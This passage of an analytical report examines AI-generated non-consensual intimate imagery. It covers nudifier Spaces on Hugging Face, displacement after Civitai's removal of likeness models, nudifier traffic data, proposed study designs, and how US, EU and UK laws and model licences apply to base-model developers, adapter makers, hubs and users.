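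The researchers also could not tell how many of the unrecognised faces came from an image generator. The study's main warning would hold even if many did. If half of the 655 people whom users wanted to undress or sexualise were invented, users would still have made more than 300 requests targeting real people in one week, on a few Spaces that nobody had promoted.

For good ethical reasons, none of the three tests followed a request through to a finished picture of a real person. The models could make such pictures, the Spaces' code rarely included measures to block them, and users asked for them. Some abuse therefore very likely occurred, but the study cannot establish how much.

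The bigger problem in judging displacement is that there is no earlier measurement to compare these with. The experiment took place about a year after Civitai's ban, and nobody asked the users what they had used before. They may have switched from likeness models or never have heard of them. The 3.6% figure suggests the latter, since Civitai's models mostly depicted celebrities, though an AI classifier will not recognise everyone with an Instagram following.

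### How Hugging Face and governments responded

Bouchaud and Semenzin showed Hugging Face their findings before publication and included some of its feedback. The company reportedly said it was working on the "gap" in developers' safeguards but could not filter across the whole platform. Bouchaud disagreed. Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026) reported his comments that Hugging Face applied no safeguards of its own and left the choice to developers. His group wanted the company to filter prompts, uploaded photographs and finished images centrally.

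Moderation is difficult partly because several parties share responsibility for one tool. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) notes that the platform, the model's publisher, the application's developer and the company that runs the computation may all be different. This also makes displacement within Hugging Face very easy, because the model remains when the company deletes a Space, and anybody can build another Space around it. Removing Spaces one at a time would lead to the same displacement as with archived adapters, but faster.

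Two days after the study came out, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face for the Joint Economic Committee. She questioned the company's claim about filtering and asked what review a Space went through before the public could use it. She also asked how many tools the company had identified as capable of making NCII, and how many it had removed. Those two numbers, with dates, would be more useful than anything now public for judging whether the company was reducing access.

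Hassan also asked how a person could notify Hugging Face that someone had used one of its tools to make intimate images of her. This is harder with an image editor than with a likeness model, because the editor has no file of her that she could ask the hub to delete. She could report the editor itself, but it would work equally well on anyone else, and she may not know which editor the person used. If abuse is moving from likeness models to editors, removal on request will protect fewer people, even if hubs answer every request promptly.

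Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service that receives reports of illegal content online.

In August, AI Forensics followed its study with a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to undress people, so Hugging Face had at least one practical way to start finding them. The company had not changed its written content policy by late October. It may have tightened enforcement without changing the policy, and repeating the July tests would be the simplest way to find out.

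### Traffic before and after the closures of 2025

If people who lost access to likeness models turned to nudifiers, the nudifiers' traffic should have risen after Civitai's ban in May 2025. Indicator tracked ten of the leading nudifier sites and found that they received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, before the ban. MrDeepFakes, a large site for sharing sexual fakes of well-known women, also closed that year.

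An increase of 4% is about 400,000 visits a month. This is only weak evidence against a mass migration, because Civitai's users could easily have moved to nudifiers without a noticeable effect on the total. The number of people buying Civitai's credits fell by 15,700 between April and September. If all of them had started visiting a nudifier once a week, the ten sites would have gained around 68,000 visits a month, or 0.7%, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

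Advertising could also hide the effect of removals on traffic to other sites, because a site that buys thousands of advertisements can gain visitors whatever happens to Civitai or MrDeepFakes. Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudifying tools on Facebook and Instagram in the weeks after September 10, and more than 25,000 over the year.

The closure of MrDeepFakes is an imperfect comparison because people went there mainly to watch and share fakes, whereas they go to a nudifier to make them. Closing a site where people publish abuse may reduce its spread without affecting how much they produce. Indicator draws roughly this distinction, crediting the closure as progress against distribution but finding that fakes were as easy to make as ever.

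There is a stronger hint of movement among the nudifiers. Visits to one of the best-known sites reached 1.98 million in October, more than double its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. If it was one of the ten, the other nine must together have lost visitors, since total traffic grew by much less than this one site's did. The periods do not match exactly, but users seem to switch between these services quite readily. If a government or payment company closed one nudifier, its competitors would probably pick up many of the customers.

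Likeness models can be harder to replace than nudifiers. A nudifier works on any photograph, so its customers can get the same service from another site within minutes. Someone who wants a model of a particular minor celebrity has to find that model or train one. If nobody archived the model, the nearest substitute takes more effort or gives a different result.

### How to tell a reduction from a move

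The archivists' failure to save everything has created the conditions for a good study. Some people's models survived on other sites, while other people's models apparently vanished. Researchers could compare the two groups by counting the sexual fakes of each that appeared on public forums before and after the ban:

effect of removal = (change for people whose models vanished) − (change for people whose models survived)

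As an invented example, suppose that people whose models survived and people whose models were removed each appeared, as a group, in 1,000 fakes a month before May 2025. Afterwards, the first group appears in 900 a month and the second in 600. The first group's fall of 100 reflects whatever affected everyone, such as a forum losing members. The second group's fall of 400 reflects both that and the loss of the models. Removal would then have prevented about 300 fakes a month, or 30% of the original number.

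If the number of fakes fell equally in both groups, or fell in neither, people had presumably found other ways to make the pictures. The researchers could test this directly by counting fakes made from scratch separately from those made by altering a photograph. If from-scratch fakes declined for women whose models had vanished and altered photographs rose by the same amount, the abuse had moved to photo-editing tools. *From Celebrities to Anyone* already used software that estimates which base model produced an image, so part of the method exists.

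Researchers would have to compare people of similar popularity, because archivists may have saved the models most in demand, and interest in a rising star changes differently from interest in a forgotten one. They could match people whose models had similar numbers of downloads before the ban. They would also need forum data from before May 2025, which may be difficult to recover because threads on 4chan disappear quickly. The two main studies of 4chan began collecting posts after the ban.

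An easier study could compare downloads before and after the ban. Hugging Face publishes recent download counts for its models, and Hawkins and colleagues used them in 2024. Somebody with the researchers' list of hashes could add up the monthly downloads of every archived copy and compare the total with the same models' earlier downloads on Civitai. If the copies drew 5% of the earlier downloads, the ban would have cut off most new users, at least through these two sites. If they drew 80%, the ban would mostly have moved downloads from one site to the other. The count would miss private exchanges, and automated copying by archivists could inflate it.

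For editors, the best opportunity for a before-and-after comparison may be the European Union's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, which the European Parliament approved in June 2026 and which is planned to start on December 2. Bouchaud and Semenzin's experiment provides a baseline from a few months earlier. They recorded the language of each request but not the user's location, so a second round could compare languages spoken mostly inside the EU, such as Polish and Italian, with languages spoken mostly outside it.

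A second study would need to be much larger than the first. With 1,081 requests in 33 languages, the average language had only about 33 requests, so an estimate that 73% of them were sexual could be off by 15 percentage points either way. Pooling the languages and running the Spaces for several months would help. It would also help to count the sexual requests that arrive each week as well as their share of the total, since a ban that drove away every kind of user equally would leave the share unchanged.

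## Whom laws and licences bind when a model is modified

The European Union's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) applies from December 2, 2026. It suits a nudifying app fairly well, because one company usually builds the app, runs it and returns the picture, whereas more people or companies handle a likeness model.

Suppose a company releases a base model, and a man trains an adapter for it on photographs of a woman he knows. He posts the adapter on a hub with sample pictures that show her clothed. A stranger downloads it, loads it onto a checkpoint known for generating pornography and makes nude pictures of her. The law binds the stranger most clearly, at least if he publishes the pictures. It also binds the hub if the hub displays or generates such pictures. Hardly any law targets the adapter itself, unless somebody made it to produce images of child abuse.

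| Party | Clearest duty | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Documentation, for larger models in the EU | Whether US courts will treat a model with weak safeguards as a defective product |
| Adapter maker | Not to publish intimate sample pictures | Whether the adapter itself breaks EU privacy law |
| Hub, as host | To remove reported intimate pictures, within 48 hours in the US | Whether the same duty covers a model file |
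| Hub, as operator of a generator | Reasonable safeguards, in the EU | Who is responsible when a user built the application |
| User | Not to publish the pictures | Whether making them in private is an offence, which depends on the country |

### The developer of the base model

No US federal law requires developers to make image generators incapable of producing NCII, but a court could hold a developer responsible under ordinary liability law. In July 2026 the plaintiffs in a class action against SpaceXAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, added Stability AI as a defendant, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). In the claims against Stability AI, three Tennessee teenagers allege that a perpetrator made abuse images of them with a phone app that relied on the company's image tools. The plaintiffs accuse both companies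 of negligence and defective product design, among other things.

The plaintiffs argue that Stability AI knew how to build a safer model because it had already done so. It filtered sexual pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. The plaintiffs allege in their complaint, CyberScoop reported, that the company rolled back its protections after users objected. Stability AI told NPR, the US public radio network, that it had "implemented robust safeguards" and that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong."

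*Video Deepfake Abuse*, a December 2025 paper, offers some support for the plaintiffs' technical claim. It reports 37,075 sexual models on Civitai based on Stable Diffusion 1 and only 186 based on version 2, about 199 times fewer. Much of that gap reflects version 2's general unpopularity. There were 0.49 sexual models for every non-sexual one based on version 1 and 0.20 for version 2, which implies about 75,700 non-sexual models for version 1 and 930 for version 2, an 81-fold difference. Relative to non-sexual models, sexual models were therefore about two and a half times rarer for version 2. The filtering may also have caused some of version 2's unpopularity, as the plaintiffs' lawyer argues.

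Some states have gone further than Congress. Arkansas passed a law in April 2025 that lets its attorney general sue the developer or provider of image-generation technology used to make a deepfake, if the technology lacked reasonable safeguards. Minnesota has a new law banning "nudify" apps, according to *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026), a notice from the plaintiffs' law firm Lieff Cabraser.

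In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. These duties do little to protect people depicted by someone else's adapter. The Act also has rules on labelling deepfakes, which regulators were to begin enforcing in August 2026, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). A label can stop viewers from believing that a fake nude is real, but the woman it depicts still hasn't consented to it.

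### The adapter maker and the one-third rule

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider under the AI Act and take on some of a developer's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this applies only to modifications that change the model significantly. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

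An adapter comes nowhere near that. The model card for early Stable Diffusion, a page of technical information from its developers, gives 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 processors. A third of that is 50,000 hours. Hawkins and colleagues reported that making a likeness model could take as little as 15 minutes on one card:

0.25 hours ÷ 150,000 hours ≈ 0.0000017

This is about two parts in a million. The man would have to run his card for almost six years to cross the threshold. Hours are only an approximation, since the guidelines count arithmetic operations and a home graphics card differs in speed from an A100, but that difference is far smaller than the 200,000-fold gap. Even a three-hour run would use only 20 parts in a million.

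The rule considers each modification separately, and adding up many people's adapters would not change much anyway. Civitai reported that users trained 446,000 adapters on the site in 2024. At 15 minutes each, their training would total about 111,500 hours, less than it took to train this one base model.

Early Stable Diffusion may not count as a general-purpose model. The guidelines use 10²³ training operations as the usual starting point, and the model's 150,000 A100-hours of training probably come to somewhat less at realistic processor speeds.

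The threshold is a sensible way to spare people who make small changes from a developer's paperwork. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to the harm an adapter can do, which depends mostly on whose face it reproduces and how people use it. Lowering the threshold would not help the woman much, because the maker would mainly have to document his modification and would not have to ask her permission.

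The ban on systems that make NCII has no such threshold. But under the AI Act's recitals, a model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. Someone who uploads only an adapter has therefore probably not put an AI system on the market, while someone who builds a Space around it probably has. A regulator could argue that an adapter advertised for making nude pictures of a named woman is part of a prohibited system, but nobody has yet tested this argument. Releasing a system under an open-source licence does not avoid the ban, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover prohibited practices.

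EU privacy law may apply to the adapter more directly. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion on when an AI model contains personal data. One of its examples of a model that cannot count as anonymous was a generative model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to mimic that voice. An adapter that reproduces one woman's face seems no different. If so, the man needs a legal basis for publishing it and would struggle to find one without her consent. A satirist with a model of a president would have a better defence, because privacy law has to leave room for free expression. Regulators do not appear to have applied this reasoning to likeness models on a hub, but it is a more promising route than the compute threshold.

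### Is a model file an intimate picture?

The main U.S. federal law on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Since May 19, 2026, it has required "covered platforms" to give people a way to report intimate pictures of themselves that someone published without their consent. The platform must remove a picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to locate the picture and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without their consent.

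A covered platform is, roughly, a public website or app that mainly provides a forum for user-generated content. The FTC, which enforces this duty, describes the range of covered platforms as broad in its business guidance. Civitai almost certainly qualifies, since its users had posted tens of millions of images by early 2025. Hugging Face probably does too, though it could argue that it mainly hosts software and data, which are not among the Act's examples.

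The woman can use this process against the adapter only if it counts as an "intimate visual depiction". The Act takes its definition of that phrase from a 2022 statute, which relies on federal child-abuse law for the meaning of "visual depiction". That older definition includes stored data that can become a visual image, which makes sense for digital photographs because they are stored as files. A loose reading could also cover an adapter, because software can use its numbers to make a picture of her.

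The loose reading, which treats an adapter as an intimate depiction, probably fails. Unlike a photograph file, which produces one fixed picture, an adapter produces nothing without a checkpoint, and the result then depends on the prompt and random noise. An intimate depiction must also show something specific, such as uncovered genitals or sexual conduct, and an adapter trained on clothed photographs stores no such picture. For synthetic images, the Act's definition of a "digital forgery" refers to what a reasonable person would see when viewing the depiction as a whole, and nobody can view an adapter's weights that way.

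Her case would be stronger if the man had trained the adapter on real nude photographs of her and it reproduced one of them almost exactly. The file would then be more like a stored copy of that picture, though in an unusual format. Most likeness models probably do not fit this description.

The Act is better read as requiring a hub to remove a nude sample picture from the adapter's page, but not the adapter itself. Someone can then use the adapter to make another picture, and because that picture is not an identical copy of the first, the woman has to send another request if it appears. The Act also seems not to cover a drawing or an anime-style nude of her, because it covers a synthetic picture only if it is indistinguishable from an authentic one.

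#### Suing the hub

The woman cannot easily sue the hub for ignoring her. The FTC can seek penalties for violations, but the FTC Act gives victims no express right to sue, according to JD Supra's *Abusive Images Are Posted on an Online Platform*. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also makes a suit harder. It prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, and the adapter came from the man who uploaded it.

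Section 230 does not block intellectual property claims, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether this exception covers a state-law right of publicity. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limited the exception to federal intellectual property. The Third Circuit decided in 2021, in a newsreader's case against Facebook, that the exception can include state-law publicity rights. An actress's chances could therefore depend on where she sues. A woman whose likeness has no commercial value might have a weak claim in either circuit.

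Section 230 also protects a website that removes objectionable material in good faith, so US law gives a hub plenty of freedom to delete likeness models, though it rarely requires the hub to do so.

#### Notice and action in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives the woman a better chance of getting the file itself removed. Every hosting service that serves EU users, even a small one, must let people report illegal content. A host is generally not liable for user uploads it does not know are illegal, but it loses this protection if it finds out and fails to act promptly. A sufficiently precise notice can give it that knowledge. The Act sets no fixed 48-hour limit and imposes no general duty on hosts to search everything they store.

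"Illegal content" here means any information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, either in itself or in relation to an activity. The woman can therefore report the adapter itself, not just pictures, if publishing it violates her privacy or her rights over her image. But a notice gives the host knowledge of the illegality only if a careful moderator could recognise it without detailed legal analysis. A model openly advertised as making pornography of a named woman should meet that standard, but one with a neutral page and clothed samples may not.

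Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports that before the EU adopted its ban, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, thought existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, already ensured a degree of compliance. The French referral of Hugging Face that Loupia reported could test that view, but no decision has been made public.

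### When the hub generates the picture

A hub with its own generator has a weaker claim to be a mere host because its servers make the picture, even though one user supplies the prompt and another supplied the adapter. Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for information it helped to create, and courts have not settled how this applies to generative AI. A bill backed by Senator Josh Hawley would limit the protection for claims involving the use or provision of generative AI, according to Crowell's *Federal and state regulators target AI chatbots and intimate imagery*.

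US regulators have begun to apply the 48-hour law to generators. On May 20, 2026, the day after enforcement began, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to nudifying services. It treated the services as covered platforms and said they may be violating the law by having no process for requesting removal. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation.

This is of limited use against a tool that makes NCII, because an operator could add a removal form and continue to digitally undress women. If the service returns a picture only to the person who asked for it, the picture may also not count as "published", in which case there is nothing to remove. The FTC had earlier written to large platforms about the deadline. Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance* names nine of them, which include Meta, Reddit and X but no model-sharing hub.

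By January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom had issued six fines under the Online Safety Act, including one against an AI nudification site, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026). The site was fined for not having robust age checks. In both countries, regulators could act against the service, but for breaking a rule that was not mainly about undressing people.

According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the EU ban covers AI systems designed to make NCII and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making it. The second category matters more for hubs because few general image generators are advertised as nudifiers. Civitai built and operates its generator, so it is clearly responsible for the safeguards. Responsibility for a Hugging Face Space is less clear. In a July letter for the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain what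 roles it, the Space's operator and the model's developer each have in preventing misuse.

The Space's developer looks like the system's provider. Hugging Face could be a distributor, which the AI Act defines as someone in the supply chain, other than the provider, who makes a system available in the EU. Hugging Face could argue that it is only a host and so keeps the liability protections of the Digital Services Act, which the AI Act leaves intact. That argument is more convincing for a Space nobody has reported than for one that Hugging Face promotes in its rankings or has received complaints about.

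Regulators and courts have not yet worked out what "reasonable safeguards" means for a host. A popular image editor that checks neither prompts nor finished pictures should be hard to defend, because such checks are cheap and common among commercial services. The standard cannot require preventing every abusive picture, since no image generator achieves that. A hub that runs other people's applications could make these checks a condition of using its servers, test the most popular editors and suspend those that fail. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* predicts that Ofcom, the British regulator, will look for similar measures, including limits on prompts, outputs and the manipulation of real people's pictures.

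A removable filter should not be enough for files that people download. Stable Diffusion 1 came with a filter for sexual images, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* notes that users could trivially switch it off. A stricter test might require the developer to have removed sexual material from the training data, but that would cast doubt on whether many existing open models comply. The ban's effect on hubs will depend a good deal on which test regulators choose.

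### The person who makes the pictures

If the stranger publishes a realistic nude of the woman online, he may face up to two years in prison under US federal law, or up to three if the person shown is a minor. For an adult, prosecutors must show that she did not consent, that she had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, and that she suffered harm or he intended it. The picture must also not be a matter of public concern. Threatening to publish such a fake to intimidate or extort an adult carries up to 18 months. Agreeing to have a picture made does not establish consent to its publication, which should help performers who license their likeness for limited uses.

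But the offence is publication, so the Act does not cover him if he makes the pictures for himself and shows nobody. An EU directive from 2024 has a similar limit. It requires member states to criminalise making or altering sexual material of a person and then making it available to the public. They have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

Bouchaud and Semenzin write that the newer EU ban also targets users who create NCII of real people. But the AI Act's usual definition of a user excludes personal, non-professional activity, so it is unclear how far the ban covers someone making such images alone at home.

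England and Wales went further in February 2026, making it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. The stranger would break this law as soon as he made the picture. The man who trained the adapter might not, because he made a tool and no intimate image. Someone who posts a bounty for an adapter may not break it either, but someone who requests the finished picture would.

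Police can enforce laws against private creation only if they learn of it, which is difficult when somebody runs a downloaded model offline. Websites that display the results are much easier to find. In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 sites that hosted sexual deepfake images of about 1,200 people, according to gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). No regulator or prosecutor is publicly known to have penalised a model-sharing hub for hosting a likeness model of an adult.

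### Models made to produce images of child abuse

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill contains the clearest example of a law aimed at a model itself. It creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator", which is anything made or adapted to create, or help create, images of child sexual abuse. The definition includes electronic information, so it can cover an adapter that cannot produce a picture on its own. The government announced a maximum sentence of five years. In March 2026 the bill was in its later stages in the House of Lords, and an Internet Watch Foundation report published that month expected it to become law within weeks, though offences in a new Act often come into force later than the Act itself.

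This law would solve several of the problems in the earlier example. Prosecutors would not have to show that the file was a picture, or that anyone had used it or published the results. Because possession is an offence, the law would also apply to copies on private computers, which a hub cannot remove.

The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the model to do. An adapter trained on ordinary photographs of a child actor, with no sign of a sexual purpose, would be a harder case, even though someone could combine it with a sexual adapter. The maker's messages or the forum where he posted it might reveal a sexual purpose, but a neutral page on a mainstream hub might not.

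No US federal law explicitly criminalises AI models designed to produce child abuse material. The STOP CSAM Act, a bill reintroduced in May 2025, would expand the liability of services that host or promote child abuse material. The EU is negotiating a directive that would criminalise creating, fine-tuning, possessing or distributing such models.

The British offence would be difficult to copy for likeness models of adults. Child sexual abuse images have no lawful audience, so a model made to produce them has no legitimate use to protect. A model of an adult may be a self-portrait, a licensed product or satire, and the same file can be lawful or abusive depending on whether the person depicted gave permission. Lawmakers could still prohibit models made for sexual images of a particular person who has not consented. The British government moved in this direction in December 2025 by promising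 to outlaw the creation and supply of nudification tools, and it later said it would use the same bill. Such a law would suit an app that undresses anyone, but whether it covered a likeness model with a clothed sample picture would depend on how it defined a tool.

### What a licence can do

A developer can also set conditions through its model's licence. Stability AI, for example, prohibited sexually explicit content under its acceptable use policy from the end of July 2025.

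Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) reports that the hub responded by withdrawing the affected Stability AI models from its generator, along with 563 adapters and other models derived from them. All 563 derived models remained available for download. Civitai also removed fewer than 6,000 explicit images, giving uploaders seven days to download their own. The withdrawn models were equivalent to about 0.2% of the models on the site in January 2025, and the removed images to at most 0.015% of its images.

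Stability AI and its partners had released Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL under an earlier type of licence, which grants irrevocable copyright permission subject to a fixed list of forbidden uses, including harassing people. A developer cannot simply add a new rule to that list years later. The newer licences refer to a policy that the company can update, which probably explains why the change applied only to the newer models.

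Civitai obeyed because it is an identifiable company that needs permission to offer the models commercially. The stranger in the example has no such relationship with Stability AI, which does not know that he has a copy and cannot see his prompts. To enforce its terms, Stability AI would have to find him and bring a case that would cost far more than it could recover. Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled in the United States. The woman is not a party to the licence, so she normally cannot enforce it herself.

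*Video Deepfake Abuse* calls usage terms "effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model", and its data fit this view. The licences of five of the ten video models it examined mentioned NCII. Stable Video Diffusion's licence covered it at some length, yet the model had the largest share of search results on the sexual forums in the study. A licence can change what a hub offers through its generator, but it does little to restrain someone who already has the model file.

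### Acting where misuse is concentrated

Since neither licences nor most laws reach the downloaded copy, *Video Deepfake Abuse* proposes acting earlier. It argues that a few open video models account for most sexual content and that a few sites distribute most of the modified versions. Developers and hubs could therefore prevent a good deal of harm without pursuing every user.

To test the first claim, the study selected ten families of open video models that each had more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. It searched for each name on three general and three sexual forums on Reddit, on Civitai, and on an archive of Civitai's models. It then compared each model's share of the sexual results with its share of the other results.

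| Where they searched | Model | Share of sexual results | Share of other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% | 24.0% |
| Reddit | Wan 2.x, from Alibaba | 40.1% | 15.8% |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | Wan 2.x | 62.0% | 41.2% |
| Videos on Civitai | Wan 2.x | 94.1% | 90.6% |

Sexual content was concentrated in two models, which made up about 86% of the results on the sexual Reddit forums. But Wan also dominates the harmless videos in the last row. Its users may have chosen it mainly because it was the best open model available, in which case they would have moved to the next good one if Alibaba had added safeguards. The Reddit and model searches are better evidence that something about Wan specifically suited sexual use.

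The study counted all sexual content, assuming this was a reasonable guide to NCII. That assumption is doubtful for likeness models because Civitai had banned them months before the searches, so most of the sexual models and videos there presumably depicted invented people. The study also covered only open models, though it acknowledges that Grok, a closed system, produced up to 7,751 sexualised images in an hour when it was misused in the winter of 2025–26.

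The researchers have less direct evidence that distribution is concentrated, because they chose which sites to search and did not measure how many models came from other sites. Their searches of Civitai and Hugging Face for suggestive terms returned over 26,000 models, but they caution that such a term in a model's name is not a clear sign of abuse.

The researchers also answer the objection that action is pointless once a capable model is public. They compare NCII with digital piracy, citing evidence that removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although determined users could still find copies. The comparison supports the idea that inconvenience changes behaviour, but it probably overstates the effect here, because people who want fake nudes have no lawful alternative to buy, as would-be film pirates do. But many perpetrators are teenagers, who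 may be less willing or able to assemble the tools themselves.

Developers and hubs can take different steps against the pictures in the example. A developer can filter sexual material from the training data, or train the model afterwards to suppress it. One method cited in the paper resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images while still letting the model learn from harmless ones. None of the ten developers reported testing whether their safeguards survived fine-tuning, and it would be reasonable to require such a test before release. But a developer can hardly stop people from teaching a model a new face without also stopping them from teaching it a toy or a pet.

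A hub can refuse to host the adapter that supplies the face, even when the base model is already public. New safeguards from Stability AI or Alibaba would not change the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wan that people already have. For those models, there is a stronger case for acting at the hub than at the developer. Current law nevertheless places fewer duties on the hub for the adapter than for a single nude picture on the adapter's page.
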